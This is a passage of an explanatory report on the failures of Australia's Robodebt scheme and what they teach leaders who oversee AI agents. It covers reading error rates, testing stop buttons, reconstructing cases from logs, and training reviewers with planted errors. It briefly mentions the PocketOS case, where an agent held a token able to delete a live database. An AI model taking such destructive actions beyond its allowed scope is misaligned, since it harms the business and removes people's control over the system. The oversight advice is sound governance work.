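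The department treated complaints much the same way. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. The Commission found the head failed to engage with them. Welfare groups described the faults of averaging in detail, and ministers responded by changing the website and the letters. Several people with Robodebt debts died by suicide, but neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response.

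An outside review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, made things worse. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission found that both departments had misled the Ombudsman's office or avoided its questions.

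The government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that such debts had no proper basis. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further $1.751 billion in debts. The scheme was supposed to save $4.8 billion, but it saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million.

### What Australia has changed since

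The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted in the Commission's report (the Commission lists 57). Two directly concern automated decisions. In one, the Commission wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and rules that outside experts could examine. In the other, it proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

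By September 2026, the general framework still didn't exist. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September, an independent member of parliament introduced a bill to create a mandatory framework. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill while developing its own safeguards.

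There have been narrower changes:

- **Drafting new laws:** the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express authority in legislation if a system will itself make an administrative decision under that legislation. Officials have to consider this before the drafting starts.
- **Wider problems:** Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* describes the return of the Administrative Review Council, which can inquire into faults that affect many decisions.
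- **Privacy policies:** from 10 December 2026 these must include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. A government department under pressure to find savings could still have reasons not to look for bad news.

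### Which failures needed technical knowledge

Some of Robodebt's faults were technical. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name was written in two different ways. A leader couldn't have found these faults by thinking about the scheme, but it would have helped to ask whether anyone had tested it with real users. The department had postponed that testing until after the launch.

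The most damaging failures needed no knowledge of software.

| Failure | Question that could have exposed it | Who could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging misjudged people with uneven income | "What happens to somebody who worked for half the year?" | Anyone with a calculator |
| The law required actual fortnightly income | "May I read the legal advice, and has anything changed since?" | A lawyer |
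| About 60% of people in the pilot didn't respond | "What did the pilot show that we hadn't expected?" | Anyone who had read the results |
| The tribunal kept rejecting averaging | "Does the reason for this ruling apply to other debts?" | The appeals staff |

But asking isn't always enough. In March 2018, a new head of Human Services read about one of the tribunal's rulings and asked her chief lawyer, "Did we make an error?" The lawyer said no. She later asked more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and was told that decision-makers could rely on the best available evidence. The Commission thought it reasonable for her to trust the lawyer's opinion of the ruling so early in the job, but found that the lawyer had no reasonable basis for presenting the legal position as strong. A year later, the department head told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", which the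 Commission found misleading.

Her questions made it easy for officials to reassure her. If she had asked to see all the legal advice that either department held, she might have learned of the 2014 warning. Staff also have to be willing to give unwelcome answers. Her predecessor never received the draft briefing on the pilot in writing, and the Commission thought one possible reason was that officials feared delivering bad news. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, stresses that officials must clearly advise ministers against unlawful action, whether or not the minister asks.

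### Good and poor answers about an agent

Supervising an agent takes five skills: stating what it may do on its own, reading an error rate and a catch rate, knowing who can stop it, asking for a case to be reconstructed, and spotting patterns in complaints. Suppose a furniture shop has an agent that pays refunds of up to 100 euros on its own and proposes larger ones to staff. The shop's managing director could ask the following questions.

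| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do without asking anyone? | "Only routine refunds." | "It can refund up to 100 euros to the card the customer paid with. The software blocks anything else. I checked the settings on Monday." |
| How often is it wrong, and how many errors do we catch? | "It's 98% accurate, and staff check the big ones." | "We rechecked 300 refunds it had paid alone, and six were wrong. We also planted 50 wrong proposals among the larger refunds, and staff caught 30." |
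| Who can stop it tonight? | "IT can." | "The duty manager. She stopped it in a test last month. It took four minutes, and new requests waited in a queue." |
| What happened with this refund from March? | "The AI decided that the customer qualified." | "It read the order, found our old returns policy and paid 80 euros. Nobody had replaced the policy file. Here is the log." |
| What do this month's complaints have in common? | "There were only 14, and we resolved them all." | "Nine involve gift cards. Staff now handle those requests, and we're rechecking the other gift-card refunds." |

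The poor answers could all be true. "98% accurate" matches the six errors in 300, but the director can't tell what anyone measured. Similarly, Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither number measured errors, because the 80% included debts that averaging had created.

The director also has to know which refunds each rate covers. Suppose the shop gets 2,000 requests a month. The agent settles 1,800 alone and sends staff a proposal for the other 200. If 2% of the 1,800 are wrong, there are 36 errors. If 10% of the 200 proposals are wrong, staff see 20 errors, catch 12 at their rate of 60%, and miss eight. Of the 44 remaining errors, 36 are in refunds that nobody reviews. Training the reviewers could prevent at most eight errors, so the director should first look at which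 refunds the agent may pay alone.

The director should ask for the date the agent's stop button was last tested. An untested button may turn off the chat window but leave a nightly payment run going. The person who can press it must also be allowed to use it without first finding a senior manager.

The director should choose which case the team reconstructs, because the team would probably pick one with a complete log. An honest answer may include "we don't know why the model did that", but the team should be able to say what the model read, what it did and which settings allowed it.

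Patterns in complaints are easy to miss when few people complain. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) quotes Carney's estimate that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts, or about one in 2,000. A leader who judged the scheme by the number of appeals would have thought it was working well.

Sorting complaints by cause instead of by outcome helps staff find other customers with the same problem. Labels such as "gift card" or "worked part of the year" identify a cause that others may share, while "refunded" and "apologised" describe what staff did afterwards. When a complaint turns out to be justified, somebody should search for similar cases among people who didn't complain. They should do the same when a court or tribunal rules against the organisation, even if it has already paid the person who won.

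### Do agents demand more technical knowledge?

Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, so one worked example was enough to expose the fault. Leaders arguably need more evidence to judge an AI agent, because it may handle a case correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. If an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, a demonstration with ten refunds will still go perfectly about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of ten is about 0.6), so a director learns very little from watching it.

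Agents also change when a supplier replaces the model or alters a default setting, and their permissions are harder to check than a formula. The founder of PocketOS ran a software company and still didn't know that one of his tokens could delete the live database. A leader who has never heard of tokens is unlikely to ask about them.

The opposing argument is that leaders can do all of this without understanding how a model works. Anybody can ask, for example, "What is the worst thing it could delete?" Technical knowledge didn't protect PocketOS, and many developers who use coding agents approve risky actions without looking closely. Even the engineers who build models can't fully explain why a model made a particular choice, so a leader who learned to program would still have to judge the agent by its results.

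The second argument is stronger on asking questions, but the first is right about judging the answers. A leader could have tested Robodebt's formula with a calculator, but a director can't tell by looking whether an agent's settings block payments above 100 euros. Leaders of organisations that use agents therefore need two things that Robodebt's leaders could have managed without: enough knowledge of statistics to distrust a small sample, and a technical adviser who doesn't report to the team that runs the agent. Every few months, the adviser can pick one of the team's answers and check it against the settings and logs.

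Every figure also needs a date, because "six errors in 300" means little if the supplier changed the model the week after the test. The director can ask what has changed since then, including the model, the instructions, the tools and the kind of requests customers send.

### AI literacy and training

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to address their staff's AI literacy, which is the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The article covers an AI agent that handles refunds because, unlike the Act's duties on human oversight, it isn't limited to high-risk systems.

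In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the AI literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Lawmakers kept the duty but softened it. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

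The change is understandable, since no employer can guarantee what someone will remember from a course. But it may also let a company comply without ever finding out whether its training works. Attendance records, for example, don't show who would notice a wrong refund.

The survey of developers who use coding agents gave reason to doubt that information alone makes people better overseers. But it didn't test a training course, and practice with realistic errors may work better than a list of risks.

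Asking people how competent they feel doesn't establish whether they can do the job, because people can feel in control while catching few problems, as the study of permission rules showed. A survey in which executives or board members rate their own understanding of AI likewise measures their confidence.

An organisation can test its own training with planted errors. Suppose it trains 20 of its 40 reviewers, chosen at random, in March and the other 20 in May. In April, it plants five wrong proposals in each reviewer's work, 100 in each group. If the trained group catches 65 and the untrained group 40, the course probably helped. If the figures are 52 and 48, the difference could easily be chance. As in the hospital's test, the organisation should also plant some proposals that are unusual but correct. Repeating the test in the autumn would show whether the effect lasts.

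Directors can also practise spotting a false answer. Someone outside the project team prepares a set of answers about one of the organisation's agents, including one that is plausible and confidently worded but false. The directors then have half an hour to find it, and may ask for any log, setting or test result.
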